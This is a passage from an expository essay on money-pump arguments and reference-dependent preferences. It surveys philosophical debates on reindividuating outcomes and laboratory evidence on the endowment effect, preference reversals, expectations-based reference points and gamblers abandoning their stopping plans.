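2. landscape, portrait, still life, with $200 paid
3. landscape, portrait, with $100 paid
4. landscape throughout, with nothing paid

This ranking contains no cycle. The best and worst histories both end with the landscape on her wall, but they are different histories. Each swap moves her one step up the ranking, and she would have agreed to all three if the dealer had proposed them together on the first day. He has sold her variety, so she is no more his victim than someone who pays for a round trip and ends up at home with less money.

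### A defence that covers everything

Anyone can write a ranking of whole histories that fits any series of trades, by putting each longer history above the shorter ones. If such a ranking is enough to make an agent coherent, then the ban on cyclic preferences doesn't rule out any behaviour.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for preferences that depend on the rejected alternative instead of the past. The best-known example is from *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed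 by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives a less sympathetic example than Maurice. Herb buys shares only for the return, yet he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat because he has odd feelings about particular pairings. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's ranking is as orderly as Maurice's. Redescribing outcomes in this way can remove any cycle, so a theory of rationality needs a reason to allow it for Maurice but not for Herb.

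### Differences that justify a preference

Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and it must affect how good the outcome is. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may count staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Herb cares only about returns, and the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares he turned down, so he can't count holding them as two outcomes on that basis.

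This principle also distinguishes cases of moving reference points in which the trades look alike. The woman with the landscape has lived with two other pictures and sees her own afresh, which seems a good reason to prefer that history. An investor who sells a share at noon and pays a fee to buy it back at the same price an hour later has a claim to the same dividends as before, and owning something else in the meantime has not made the share any better.

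Gustafsson makes a similar distinction in discussing an example by Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Once the coin has selected Abigail, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson accepts this as rational, because a treat given fairly is a different outcome from a treat given unfairly. But he thinks it is irrational for an agent at the last step of a money pump to care for its own sake about the fact that it could once have kept A for free. That opportunity is gone whatever the agent does now, so it is a sunk cost.

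He also corrects a flaw in Broome's wording. Some outcomes may be so unlike each other that it is irrational to prefer one to the other and also irrational to be indifferent between them. Broome's principle would count them as the same outcome, since no preference between them is rational. Gustafsson therefore treats outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them.

Both versions conflict with a view that many decision theorists take from David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and only combinations of preferences can be. Broome argues that supporters of this view must either call some single preferences irrational or accept every pattern of choice as rational.

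Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, tried to save the Humean view by asking about choices nobody can face. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and staying at home without being cowardly, because turning down mountaineering is what makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine the choice. If he would prefer to stay at home, his ranking is consistent and his apparent cycle is harmless. If he wouldn't, or if he had never noticed the cycle and doesn't care about cowardice, he is irrational.

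The test seems both too easy and too hard. Filipović points out that Herb can pass it by reporting that he prefers Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice but has it because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reason seems as good as his, but it doesn't support preferring staying at home to mountaineering in the imagined choice. Dreier could ask her about every other imaginary pairing, but then people would have to work through a long list of impossible choices before they could call themselves rational.

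Mamou prefers to let a separate theory determine which description of the outcomes is right. Decision theory starts from that description, which includes everything the agent cares about, and only then checks for cycles. Maurice may list three outcomes or four, but he can't use both lists. Filipović replies that Herb would sincerely list four outcomes, so decision theory rules out almost nothing until someone supplies the separate theory.

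Of these proposals, only Broome's gives a clear reason to reject Herb's excuse, but it requires judging which differences matter, and that can be hard. Filipović imagines Maurice at home watching a documentary about mountains and feeling silly doing so after turning down the real ones. It is unclear whether feeling silly is a justifier. The same doubt applies to loss aversion. The pain of parting with a possession can justify a preference between histories if it is a real part of how well someone's life goes, but probably not if it is a passing distortion that the person would rather be without.

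### Coherent agents can still lose money

Splitting the outcomes does not protect Maurice from an exploiter. Filipović describes Maurice paying to swap a mountaineering trip for Rome, then paying again to stay at home instead. The exploiter then offers him the mountaineering trip. Refusing it would be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with.

Broome replies that this is unfair, because the exploiter's offer has turned a harmless stay at home into a cowardly one. He compares it to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović objects that the exploiter knows nothing Maurice doesn't know, and that a requirement of rationality should protect people from such trades if it has practical value.

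Broome's point clears Maurice of irrationality, but he has still paid three fees. An exploiter can take money from an agent with an adaptive threshold in much the same way. If he tells a manager about a rival's success, she becomes dissatisfied with results that satisfied her a minute earlier. He can then sell her a remedy, even though her preferences over histories may be coherent throughout.

### Asking about the whole sequence

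One way to check whether an agent really has the preferences its defender claims is to show it the whole sequence and the total cost before trading starts, and ask whether it would choose this over staying put. The woman with the landscape would, but Mr S. presumably would not pay $75 to end up with the job he started with.

The check is stricter if the agent trades tickets instead of goods. Suppose the dealer sells tickets for the picture that will hang on the woman's wall next year, and makes all three offers in one afternoon. If she starts with the landscape ticket and pays to trade through the other two and back to it, she cannot have paid for variety, because she has seen no other picture in the meantime.

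For some of the formal models, the answer depends on whether the numbers measure pleasure or only predict choices. In Munro and Sugden's three-bundle cycle with a fee of a dollar per swap, the agent values the final result at −3, since it gets its own bundle back and has paid $3. It would therefore refuse the sequence as a whole. But it values the three swaps, after fees, at 1, 1 and 2 as they happen. If these figures measure pleasure the agent feels, the round is worth 4 to it, and the exploiter is more like someone selling an enjoyable experience. If they only predict what the agent will accept, it has paid $3 without getting that pleasure in return.

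Another limit of the test is that it compares the sequence only with staying put, so an agent could pass it and still overpay. The woman might like three swaps better than none but like one swap best of all. A fuller test would let her choose from every available plan. Gustafsson discusses a rule of this kind, Ahmed's self-regulation, under which an agent avoids any option that may lead to a result it would not have picked from all the available plans. Such an agent refuses to pay a dollar to keep A. Gustafsson objects that, by backward reasoning, paying is still the rational choice for an agent with cyclic preferences. Ahmed replies that the agent still keeps its dollar.

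Keeping A may also be impossible. The victim of Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter would reject the sequence if she could keep A without facing further offers, but she can't. Failing the test therefore shows that an agent's preferences cost it money, but not that any of its choices was a mistake.

Another problem is that the test relies on the agent's judgment at the start, and an agent whose level has moved may later disagree with that judgment. This matters little when current holdings set the reference point, because after a full cycle the agent holds the same goods and judges by the same standard as before. It matters more when the agent ends up with a different standard. The drug user in Apesteguia and Ballester's example would refuse the large dose beforehand but approve of it afterwards. Siding with his earlier judgment needs a separate argument, such as that sellers should not profit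 from preferences they have created.

### Habits

Economists already treat one kind of dependence on the past as ordinary. In models of habit formation, what people consumed before affects how much they want now. Munro and Sugden mention two versions. One is addiction, where smoking this year makes a person need nicotine next year. In the other, people build up "consumption capital", as when listening to music makes them better at enjoying it.

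Suppose a man's satisfaction with restaurant meals in any year is the number he eats that year minus half the number he ate the year before. He ate ten last year and can afford thirty in total over the next three years.

| Meals per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 8, 10, 12 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

He values ten meals in the second year at 5 if he had ten the year before, and at 6 if he had eight. Yet he has a single fixed ranking of three-year plans, with the rising plan first. If he foresees his habits and knows what offers are coming, nobody can lead him step by step to a plan he ranks below staying put, as long as staying put remains possible. A naive man is easier to exploit. A restaurant could give him free meals for a year and then charge him more, because he would not foresee how much he would miss them.

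A reference point set by customary consumption leads to the same equations, as Munro and Sugden note, although the psychology is different. We therefore cannot tell whether a person is irrational just from a formula in which past consumption changes present choices.

The equivalence does not extend to reference points set by current holdings. A person with habits gets a fresh budget in each period and consumes what she buys before choosing again. Someone who trades shares or mugs over a short period funds each trade from her existing holdings and consumes nothing until she has finished trading. Munro and Sugden allow that choices may sometimes cycle over longer periods, as fashions do. The landscape swaps belong with fashions and habits because they are a year apart, but they would not if they were all made in a single afternoon.

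### Agents that remember

An agent might also keep its cyclic preferences and avoid the pump by remembering what it has traded. Gustafsson's arguments rely on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. In online discussions of his book, critics have objected that this amounts to assuming an agent without memory. A real person can notice that she is about to pay for something she owned an hour ago, and refuse.

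*Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) makes the same point by distinguishing static from dynamic preferences. Someone might give cyclic answers when asked about each pair separately but never trade in a cycle, because she has a rule to stop as soon as she notices what is happening. Her choices then depend on the order of the offers. According to the essay, this is quite reasonable for any agent that finds difficult computations burdensome.

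Suppose the agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A refuses only the trade that would bring it back to A. It swaps A for C and then C for B, which leaves it with B and two dollars less. It has escaped the cycle, but it likes this outcome less than the A it started with. A better rule is to refuse anything it ranks below something it has already held. The agent then swaps A for C, refuses B because it once had A, and stops with C. Under this rule, it also rejects the offer to pay a dollar and keep A. It then refuses B and takes C for free.

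Defenders of money-pump arguments reply that such an agent is ignoring its own preferences. In the last example, it refuses B knowing it will end up with C, although it prefers B to C. If a preference does not guide choice even when the options are clear, it is hard to see what makes it a preference. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks the rationality of actions is a local matter. Gustafsson adds that if the agent escapes by changing its preferences, the argument has succeeded, since it was meant to show that something was wrong with the old ones.

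The critics can answer that changing one's preferences also has drawbacks. Maurice could get rid of his cycle by ceasing to care about cowardice, but he might reasonably prefer to turn down an occasional trade. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and held that arguments from losses spread over time have no force, and that only losses from choices made at a single moment count. Rabinowicz disputes this in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*.

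A formal result supports the critics on the narrower question of safety. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) defines invulnerability to money pumps and shows that behaviour can be invulnerable even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions. An agent that never trades is invulnerable too, but the behaviour the paper describes also meets a requirement of "maximal opportunism", which, as the name suggests, stops an agent from staying safe by passing up good opportunities.

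Maximal opportunism implies consistency only when combined with two further conditions. Together they imply that a single ranking accounts for the agent's choices and that those choices obey the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would choose X over Y if it rains, and also if it doesn't, must choose X before knowing the weather. Anyone who wants to derive consistent preferences from the threat of money pumps must therefore defend those two conditions as well.

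Memory helps an agent less if its reference point moves, because the agent must also choose which reference point to use when comparing an offer with its earlier holdings. If the agent in the three-bundle cycle merely refuses to return to a bundle it has already held, it stops at (3,1), having paid two dollars for a bundle it would have refused at the start. It does better if it judges every offer by its original reference point, but then its reference point no longer moves.

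## Laboratory experiments on trading what people own or expect to own

Formal models of status quo bias show that nobody can lead an agent round a cycle of trades if it always favours what it already holds. People in laboratory experiments come close to behaving this way, at least with small items that an experimenter has just given them. But researchers disagree about why, and how well the behaviour protects people against money pumps depends on the reason.

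### Mugs, chocolate and tokens

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave each student in one class a coffee mug and asked them to fill in a short questionnaire. He then showed them a large bar of Swiss chocolate, and anyone who wanted to swap held up a coloured paper marked "trade". A second class started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class started with nothing and chose between the two.

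| Started with | Students | Left with a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% |
| Nothing | 55 | 56% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% |

In Knetsch's experiment, only 11% of the mug owners and 10% of the chocolate owners swapped. A student would have to accept both trades to go from mug to chocolate and back. Even with no fee, about one student in a hundred would do so if the two decisions were unrelated, and at most one in ten if the same people always swapped. Knetsch offered each student only one swap, so his data don't show which figure is closer.

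Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, looked for the same effect in markets. They first had 44 Cornell University students trade tokens. The experimenters assigned each student a cash value for the token, so the students had no reason to become attached to it. The students made 33 trades over three rounds, as theory predicted.

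Half the students then received a mug that sold for $6 in the bookstore. If owning a mug did not affect how much students valued it, about half the mugs should have changed hands in each round, but only a fifth of the predicted trades took place. Over four such experiments with mugs, pens and folding binoculars, the students made 31% of the predicted trades in goods and 91% of those in tokens. The rules were the same for goods and tokens, so confusion or the inconvenience of trading cannot explain the difference. The gap between buying and selling prices did not shrink over four or five rounds, although the students saw the price and the number of trades after each one.

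Two more experiments added a group of choosers, who owned no mug and chose at each price between a mug and the money. Choosers and sellers faced the same options, since each went home with either a mug or cash. The median values were as follows:

| Experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

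Sellers asked for about twice what choosers thought a mug was worth. In the first experiment, buyers and choosers hardly differed, which suggests that people minded giving up the mug much more than spending the money. So people probably don't refuse a cycle of swaps because of the exploiter's small fee. Kahneman and colleagues likewise estimated that a commission of 25 cents per trade would not have changed their results much.

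### The cost of staying put

An exploiter who bought a mug from the median seller in the first of these experiments and sold one to the median buyer would lose $4.25 each time. But sellers' reluctance to trade also makes them turn down offers that would suit them. A seller who wants $7.12 refuses $7, although a typical chooser would take anything above $3.12. By the chooser's standard, she gives up $3.88. This is a forgone benefit, not a money pump, but it was common in these markets, where roughly seven in ten of the expected trades in goods did not happen.

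It is less clear whether she has made a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues regard loss aversion as a basic feature of preferences, not an error that training would remove. If parting with the mug really hurts, $7 may not be enough to compensate her. But the effect appeared within minutes, so sentimental attachment built up over time cannot explain it.

Tokens, however, produced no endowment effect, and the three researchers expected none for goods that people hold only to resell. Reluctance to sell would then not protect someone who trades for a living from a money pump, so she would have to rely on having consistent preferences.

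### Procedure and inertia

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, call Knetsch's discovery impressive but attribute it to the experimental procedure. A student who gets a mug from the experimenter may see it as a gift, or as a hint that the mug is the better item, and may not want to hand it back in front of the class. The asymmetry disappeared when Plott and Zeiler changed the procedure to remove such influences, and reappeared when they went back to the usual procedure.

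If they are right, an exploiter can lower the barrier, for instance by assigning the items by coin flip and taking answers in private. People would then swap more freely, but that alone would not make them cycle. A person with stable tastes swaps the chocolate for the mug if she prefers the mug, and then stops. Lowering the barrier therefore helps the exploiter only against people who have some other inconsistency.

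Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, accepts the effect but explains it without loss aversion. In his view, people need a motive to change anything, and their preferences are often too vague to supply one. Someone may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7. If she owns the mug, she keeps it until the offer passes $7, and if she has the money, she won't pay more than $3.

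He asked 110 undergraduates to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and could swap it, with no real effort, for one from the other city. Over 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion does not predict this result, because nobody thinks of trading one quarter for another as a loss. However, the swap was imaginary, and showing that inertia exists does not show that it accounts for a $4 gap in the value of a mug.

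The choosers' valuations are difficult for Gal to explain. If inertia holds sellers to their mugs and buyers to their money equally, choosers, who have no starting point, should value the mug near the middle, at about $5. In both experiments their median was much closer to the buyers'. Gal also discusses a study in which Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked people for a range of prices instead of a single one. The whole buying range tended to lie well below the selling range, which they took as evidence that vague preferences could not fully explain the gap. Gal replies that giving a range of prices is not the same as lacking a clear preference between two options.

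Whether inertia or loss aversion makes people reluctant to trade affects which pumps could work. Inertia stops an agent from accepting small or doubtful improvements, but not clear ones. The agent in Munro and Sugden's three-bundle cycle prefers to make every trade, so inertia would protect it only if the gains were too small to notice. With loss aversion, the reluctance grows with the value of what the owner gives up, so a pump would be harder to run with expensive objects.

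### Money pumps run on people

The best-known laboratory money pumps don't move a reference point at all. They use preference reversal, a mismatch between what people choose and what they say it is worth. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported it with pairs of bets such as these:

- **Bet A:** 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150.
- **Bet B:** 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points, otherwise lose 100.

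The bets pay almost the same on average, 385 and 386 points. Many people choose B, which they will almost certainly win, but put a higher price on A. According to Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003), Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the poor odds.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen B three times but last priced A at 550 points and B at 400. Lichtenstein took him through the trades in conversation:

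1. He pays 550 points for Bet A.
2. He swaps Bet A for Bet B, which he prefers.
3. He sells Bet B for 401 points, one more than his price.

He again has no bet and is 149 points poorer. He noticed during the second trade that he was losing money, and after the third he laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. Yet he was reluctant to change his answers. He said that pricing A below 400 would only make him "look rational" and that he would still be happier playing B. He could evidently have stopped the pump after one round without making his preferences consistent, like the agents with memory that critics of money-pump arguments describe.

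In the first trade, the student seems to have meant 550 as a selling price, since he later talks about parting with the bet, but Lichtenstein used it as a buying price. If his buying price had been half that, as is typical for mugs, she would have collected 275 points, paid out 401 and lost 126. The endowment effect can therefore block this pump too. In the early experiments that Braga reviews, 43% of choices showed the usual reversal when people stated selling prices, and 27% still did when they stated buying prices.

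Playing for real money does not obviously eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the phenomenon and, according to Braga, found that 70% of choices of the safer bet contradicted the prices when people played for money, compared with 56% when they received a fixed payment. But Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined the existing data and found that choices and prices moved closer together when incentives rewarded people for stating their true values. Under those incentives, a model of stable preferences plus random error fitted the data about as well as any model could. On that reading, an exploiter is taking advantage of random errors and cannot count on the same error in the next round.

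*Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) earlier studied reversals together with trades that profit from them. Braga notes that they added together inconsistencies in both directions. He prefers to look at the imbalance between the two, because random mistakes would produce both kinds. The total matters more to an exploiter, who can reverse the trades to also take money from someone who chooses A but prices B higher.

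Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, took money from people whose choices and prices conflicted. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe how the experiment put these people through a losing cycle of trades. People quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit when the same task came up again, and they also avoided the losing trades in new tasks with other bets.

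Later studies reviewed by Loomes and colleagues found that what people learned from a money pump also carried over to imaginary choices between experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly changed by lowering their price for the long shot. Hypothetical money pumps, in which no one lost anything real, worked as well. People who had been through a real or imagined pump also tended to value other unlikely prizes less, so the lottery sellers in the formal models could charge them less.

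These experiments show that people learn fast from an obvious loss. They show less about how often people would willingly make the trades in a money pump, because Chu and Chu's participants had to accept the trades once they had given their answers.

### What market experience removes

Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone meets an exploiter who takes their money three times in five minutes. Loomes and colleagues think people are safe from confidence tricks mainly because they follow simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than because they have consistent preferences. The important question for most people is whether they learn anything from ordinary buying and selling.

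Trading experience seems to reduce the endowment effect. In economist John List's field experiment in a sports card market, the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the people with the most trading experience. This doesn't necessarily mean that experience eliminates loss aversion, since dealers may simply regard cards as stock. Experience also doesn't make traders consistent in everything. List found that professional card dealers still made a "more is less" error, in which adding items to a set lowers what people will pay for it.

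In repeated auctions, the gap between buying and selling prices can close even if nobody has learned anything about their own preferences. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so with ten bidders the price is higher than most of the bids. If people adjust their bids towards the last price they saw, the bids rise. When people sell in such an auction, the price is lower than most of the asking prices, so the same adjustment lowers them. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler found this pattern with mugs. When they used a ninth-price rule instead, which puts the price at the other end of the range, buying prices fell and selling prices rose.

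Markets also correct only the mistakes that lose people money. Suppose a mug is worth $4 to a woman but she bids $6. If the price is $7, she doesn't buy and has no reason to change her bid. If it is $5, she buys, regrets it and bids less next time. Repetition should therefore remove errors mostly from the bids that set the price, while many other bidders can keep making them.

Loomes and colleagues tested both anomalies in repeated markets while controlling for the pull of past prices. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversal did not. Experience reduced the reluctance to trade that blocks many pumps but left an inconsistency that a pump can exploit. An experienced trader whose choices and prices are inconsistent may therefore be easier to exploit than a beginner, although someone with consistent preferences is still safe after losing the endowment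 effect.

### Do expectations set the reference point?

Most of these studies treat what a person owns as the reference point, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin's model uses what the person expects. Both accounts give the same reference point for a mug owner who expects to keep her mug. To tell them apart, experimenters have to change what people expect without changing what they own.

Early tests supported the model. Ericson and Fuster (2011), in *Expectations as Endowments*, gave people an item and varied the chance that they would be allowed to trade it. People with a lower chance of being allowed to trade were more likely to choose to keep the item. In a second experiment, people valued an item 20 to 30% more when they had a high chance of receiving it than when they had a low chance. Abeler, Falk, Goette and Huffman (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, paid people for a dull task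 either by results or with a fixed sum, and chance decided which. People worked longer when the possible fixed sum was larger, as if they were trying not to earn less than that sum.

An effect of 20 to 30% would be too small for the mug pump in which an exploiter sells at $19 and buys back at $6. In another of Kahneman and colleagues' experiments, the median prices were $2.25 for buyers and $5.75 for sellers. If the exploiter could raise the buyers' price by 30% and lower the sellers' price by the same factor, he would sell at $2.93, buy back at $4.42 and lose about $1.50 per round. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from separate experiments, but the endowment effect is clearly larger than the measured effect of expectations.

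Other tests found no effect of expectations. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, varied only the probability with which people expected to own a mug or a pen. Expectations alone reproduced none of Knetsch's result. *Randomizing Endowments* (2014) used forced exchange, in which the experimenter may swap a person's item regardless of that person's choice. Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts that people become more willing to swap as a forced swap becomes more likely, but the results consistently contradicted this prediction. Kahneman and colleagues had also noticed in informal trials that the right to receive an item later seemed to produce a weaker endowment effect than holding the item.

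### People who enjoy the swap

Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, argue that the conflicting results come from treating everyone as loss-averse. Some people are gain-loving, meaning they weight a gain more heavily than an equal loss (λ < 1), and the model's predictions change sign for them.

To see why, suppose two people each own a mug and face forced exchange, meaning that the experimenter will swap the mug for a pen with probability one half even if they refuse. In the choice-acclimating version of the model with η = 1, the options have these values.

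| | Mug worth $6, pen worth $5, λ = 3 | Mug worth $5, pen worth $6, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree to swap | 5 | 6 |
| Refuse, and perhaps lose the mug anyway | 0 | 6.9 |

The loss-averse owner prefers the mug but trades it for the pen because she dislikes not knowing which item she will end up with. The gain-loving owner prefers the pen but refuses to trade because he enjoys that uncertainty. These effects can cancel out in a group that contains both types.

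Goette and colleagues tested this on 607 people and then on another 417 in a preregistered replication. They first gave each person one of two objects and asked which they would choose and how much they wanted and liked each. They used the answers to estimate each person's λ and classified about 38% of people as gain-loving. Everyone then received one object from a new pair. Some decided whether to swap it for the other, and others faced a forced swap with probability one half.

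On average, the forced swap reduced willingness to trade by only 0.4 percentage points. But loss-averse people became more willing to trade and gain-loving people less willing, as the model predicts. If the reference point had been the object they were holding, neither group's willingness should have changed, because a forced swap only halves the chance that the decision counts. The researchers calculate that the model implies an average effect of about 5.9 percentage points for these participants, and that a reliable test would need about 2,250 people.

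Goette and colleagues tested whether the "gain-loving" people simply preferred the object they hadn't received. They fitted a model in which people differ only in taste, and it could not predict anything about the second pair of objects. They also changed their statistical method after registering the replication, but report that the original method gives similar results. The findings are good evidence that expectations matter, although their estimate of 38% depends on the model they used. Reviews of other studies, mostly of lottery choices, put the average share at 22%.

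The gain-loving minority may be the most important finding for money pumps, because the reference dependence that protects everyone else by making them reluctant to trade makes this group eager to trade. Suppose a mug and a pen are each worth $5 to a man with η = 1 and λ = 0.8, and his reference point is whatever he holds. Keeping the mug is worth 5. Swapping it for the pen and paying 50 cents is worth 4.5 + 5 − 4 − 0.4 = 5.1, so he accepts. Once he is used to owning the pen, he will, for the same reason, pay another 50 cents to get the mug back. He then has the mug again but is a dollar poorer, and the same trades can be repeated.

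This pump works only if his reference point adjusts after each swap and he does not anticipate the return trade. It does not require a third object or strong curvature in the value function. Goette and colleagues offered each person only one real swap, with the second pair of objects, so their experiment does not show whether anyone who gave up an object would then pay to get it back.

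## Experiments comparing people's plans to stop with what they do

Barberis's casino model predicts that a naive gambler will plan to stop after losses but keep playing when they occur. Testing this requires a record of the plan, which gamblers rarely write down. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found an online broker that requires its customers to record their plans. They also ran experiments where they controlled the odds and could make plans binding. Their 2023 working paper gives the detailed figures.

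### Traders who move their limits

The broker's customers mostly bet on exchange rates with borrowed money. Anyone who opens a position must set a loss limit and a gain limit, and the broker closes the position automatically if the price reaches either one. Until then, the trader can move the limits or close the position by hand. The data cover 187,521 traders and about 15.6 million positions from June 2013 to August 2015. The median position lasted 3.6 hours.

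A trader who sets the loss limit at 10% and the gain limit at 20% plans to leave after a fairly small loss but wait for a larger gain. Heimer and colleagues call this a loss-exit plan and call the reverse a gain-exit plan. Of the traders, 46% most often set loss-exit plans and 32% most often set gain-exit plans. The other 22% usually set both limits at the same distance, which was the broker's default.

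When a position was losing money, the traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it was making money, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. With borrowing taken into account, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points larger than its gain limit. Fewer than 40% of positions closed at a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains.

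The traders had real money at stake, but they knew they could change their limits, so some may never have meant to keep to them. Others may have changed their minds because of news, which would not be dynamic inconsistency, although a few hours leave little time for news. An experiment can rule out both explanations.

### Twenty-six coin tosses

A 2020 draft of the paper reported two preregistered experiments with 940 participants. By 2023 the series had grown to 2,621 participants, and the main experiment was a new one with 295 people, run online in July 2021. Each bet was a fair coin toss that either doubled a stake of 50 cents or lost it. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three versions:

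- **Single toss:** 97 people received 50 cents and could bet it once or keep it.
- **Free play:** 99 people received $13 and could bet on up to 26 tosses, stopping whenever they liked.
- **Binding plan:** 99 people had the same money and the same tosses, but first named the total gain and the total loss at which they would stop. If they then chose to play, the program stopped them at those limits.

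Of the people who played under a binding plan, 84% set a loss limit smaller than their gain limit, and 7% set a larger one. On average, they planned to stop after winning $7.99 or losing $4.20. People in free play behaved very differently.

| | Binding plan | Free play |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier people were to bet beyond round 3 if they won the first toss than if they lost it | +12 points | −27 points |
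| Chance of finishing ahead | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Chance of finishing behind | 48.6% | 35.8% |

Chance decided the first toss, so the 27-point difference in free play must be a reaction to winning or losing. The difference comes from only 81 people, though, and from the seventh round on it is small enough to be noise.

The two groups were made up of different people, and fewer chose to play when nothing bound them, so the players in each group may not have been alike. Heimer and colleagues checked this by assuming that everyone who stayed out of free play would have made a loss-exit plan. They removed that many loss-exit planners from the other group, and the two groups' results still differed.

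Of the theories they compared, prospect theory fitted the data best. Neither expected utility theory nor probability weighting without a reference point predicts the reversal. But the data don't establish which psychological mechanism causes it. *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (2023) derives loss-exit plans from salience theory, in which people give more weight to outcomes that contrast sharply with the alternative. In that theory, too, a naive person may revise the plan after starting.

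### Who wants a binding plan?

About 95% of people started betting when they had a binding plan, compared with 82% in free play. For the single toss, the rate was at least 20 percentage points lower than in either of the longer versions. This difference remained when people got the same starting money in each version, and also when they got no starting money and chose between a sure sum and a gamble.

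Heimer and colleagues interpret the 13-point gap between the binding plan and free play as demand for commitment. On this reading, about one person in eight foresees that she would break her plan and bets only if the plan is binding, like Barberis's sophisticated gambler. The people who entered free play were either naive or happy to play without a plan. But nobody in the experiment chose a binding plan over a non-binding one or paid for it, so the gap doesn't measure how much people would give up to be bound.

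A further experiment makes the interpretation harder. Heimer and colleagues asked 149 people to set limits, then told them whether the limits were binding before they decided whether to play. People with non-binding limits were just as willing to play as those with binding ones, yet when they reached a limit, 80.7% of them kept betting. The researchers call this an "illusion of commitment".

Another possible interpretation is that people like having a plan and don't much care whether it binds them. When the researchers asked people to decide whether to play before setting their binding limits, 95.6% still chose to play. So the prospect of having a plan may draw people in, but writing it down is not what does so, even if writing down a gain limit of $8 makes winning $8 easier to imagine. Either way, setting a limit in advance gave these players very little protection when they could change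 it later.

### Which choice is the mistake?

Being able to plan when to stop seems to lead at least 20% of people to start gambling when they would refuse a single toss. If they then abandon the plan, they have accepted a gamble for a pattern of results they will not get. Traders on the broker's platform face the same problem, and because the average return there is negative, they also lose money on average from gambling they would otherwise have declined.

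The coin tosses were fair, so abandoning the plan cost the participants nothing on average, but it changed the spread of results. The plans led to many small losses and a few large gains, while actual play led to many small gains and some larger losses. To find out which pattern people prefer, Heimer and colleagues turned each into a single gamble and offered both to 148 new participants, who could also keep their money. This resembles the test of showing an agent a whole sequence of trades and asking whether it wants the result. About 76% gambled, and 77% of those chose the gamble modelled on the plans over the one modelled on actual play.

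But the plan may itself be a mistake, because a prospect-theory gambler who chooses it is overweighting the jackpot. The researchers accept that neither the plan nor the play can be called the rational choice. To help decide between them, they ran a preregistered study of 160 people, who played the first round and then stated the most they were willing to win or lose in total, counting the result so far. The answers again followed the loss-exit pattern, whether people had just won or lost. The researchers therefore treat the plan as the better guide to what people want.

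This is some evidence for the plan, but the question closely resembles the one that produced the plans. It shows that people return to the loss-exit pattern when they think about totals, even mid-game, but not that thinking about totals is the right way to decide.

If the plan is the standard, prospect theory can be used to estimate the dollar value of what a gambler loses by departing from it. In the researchers' simulations, the ability to commit to a plan is worth up to 83 cents, or 166% of the stake for one round. A naive gambler who enters and then abandons his plan loses up to $1 of value. Both figures are the highest across many assumed preferences, not measurements from the participants.

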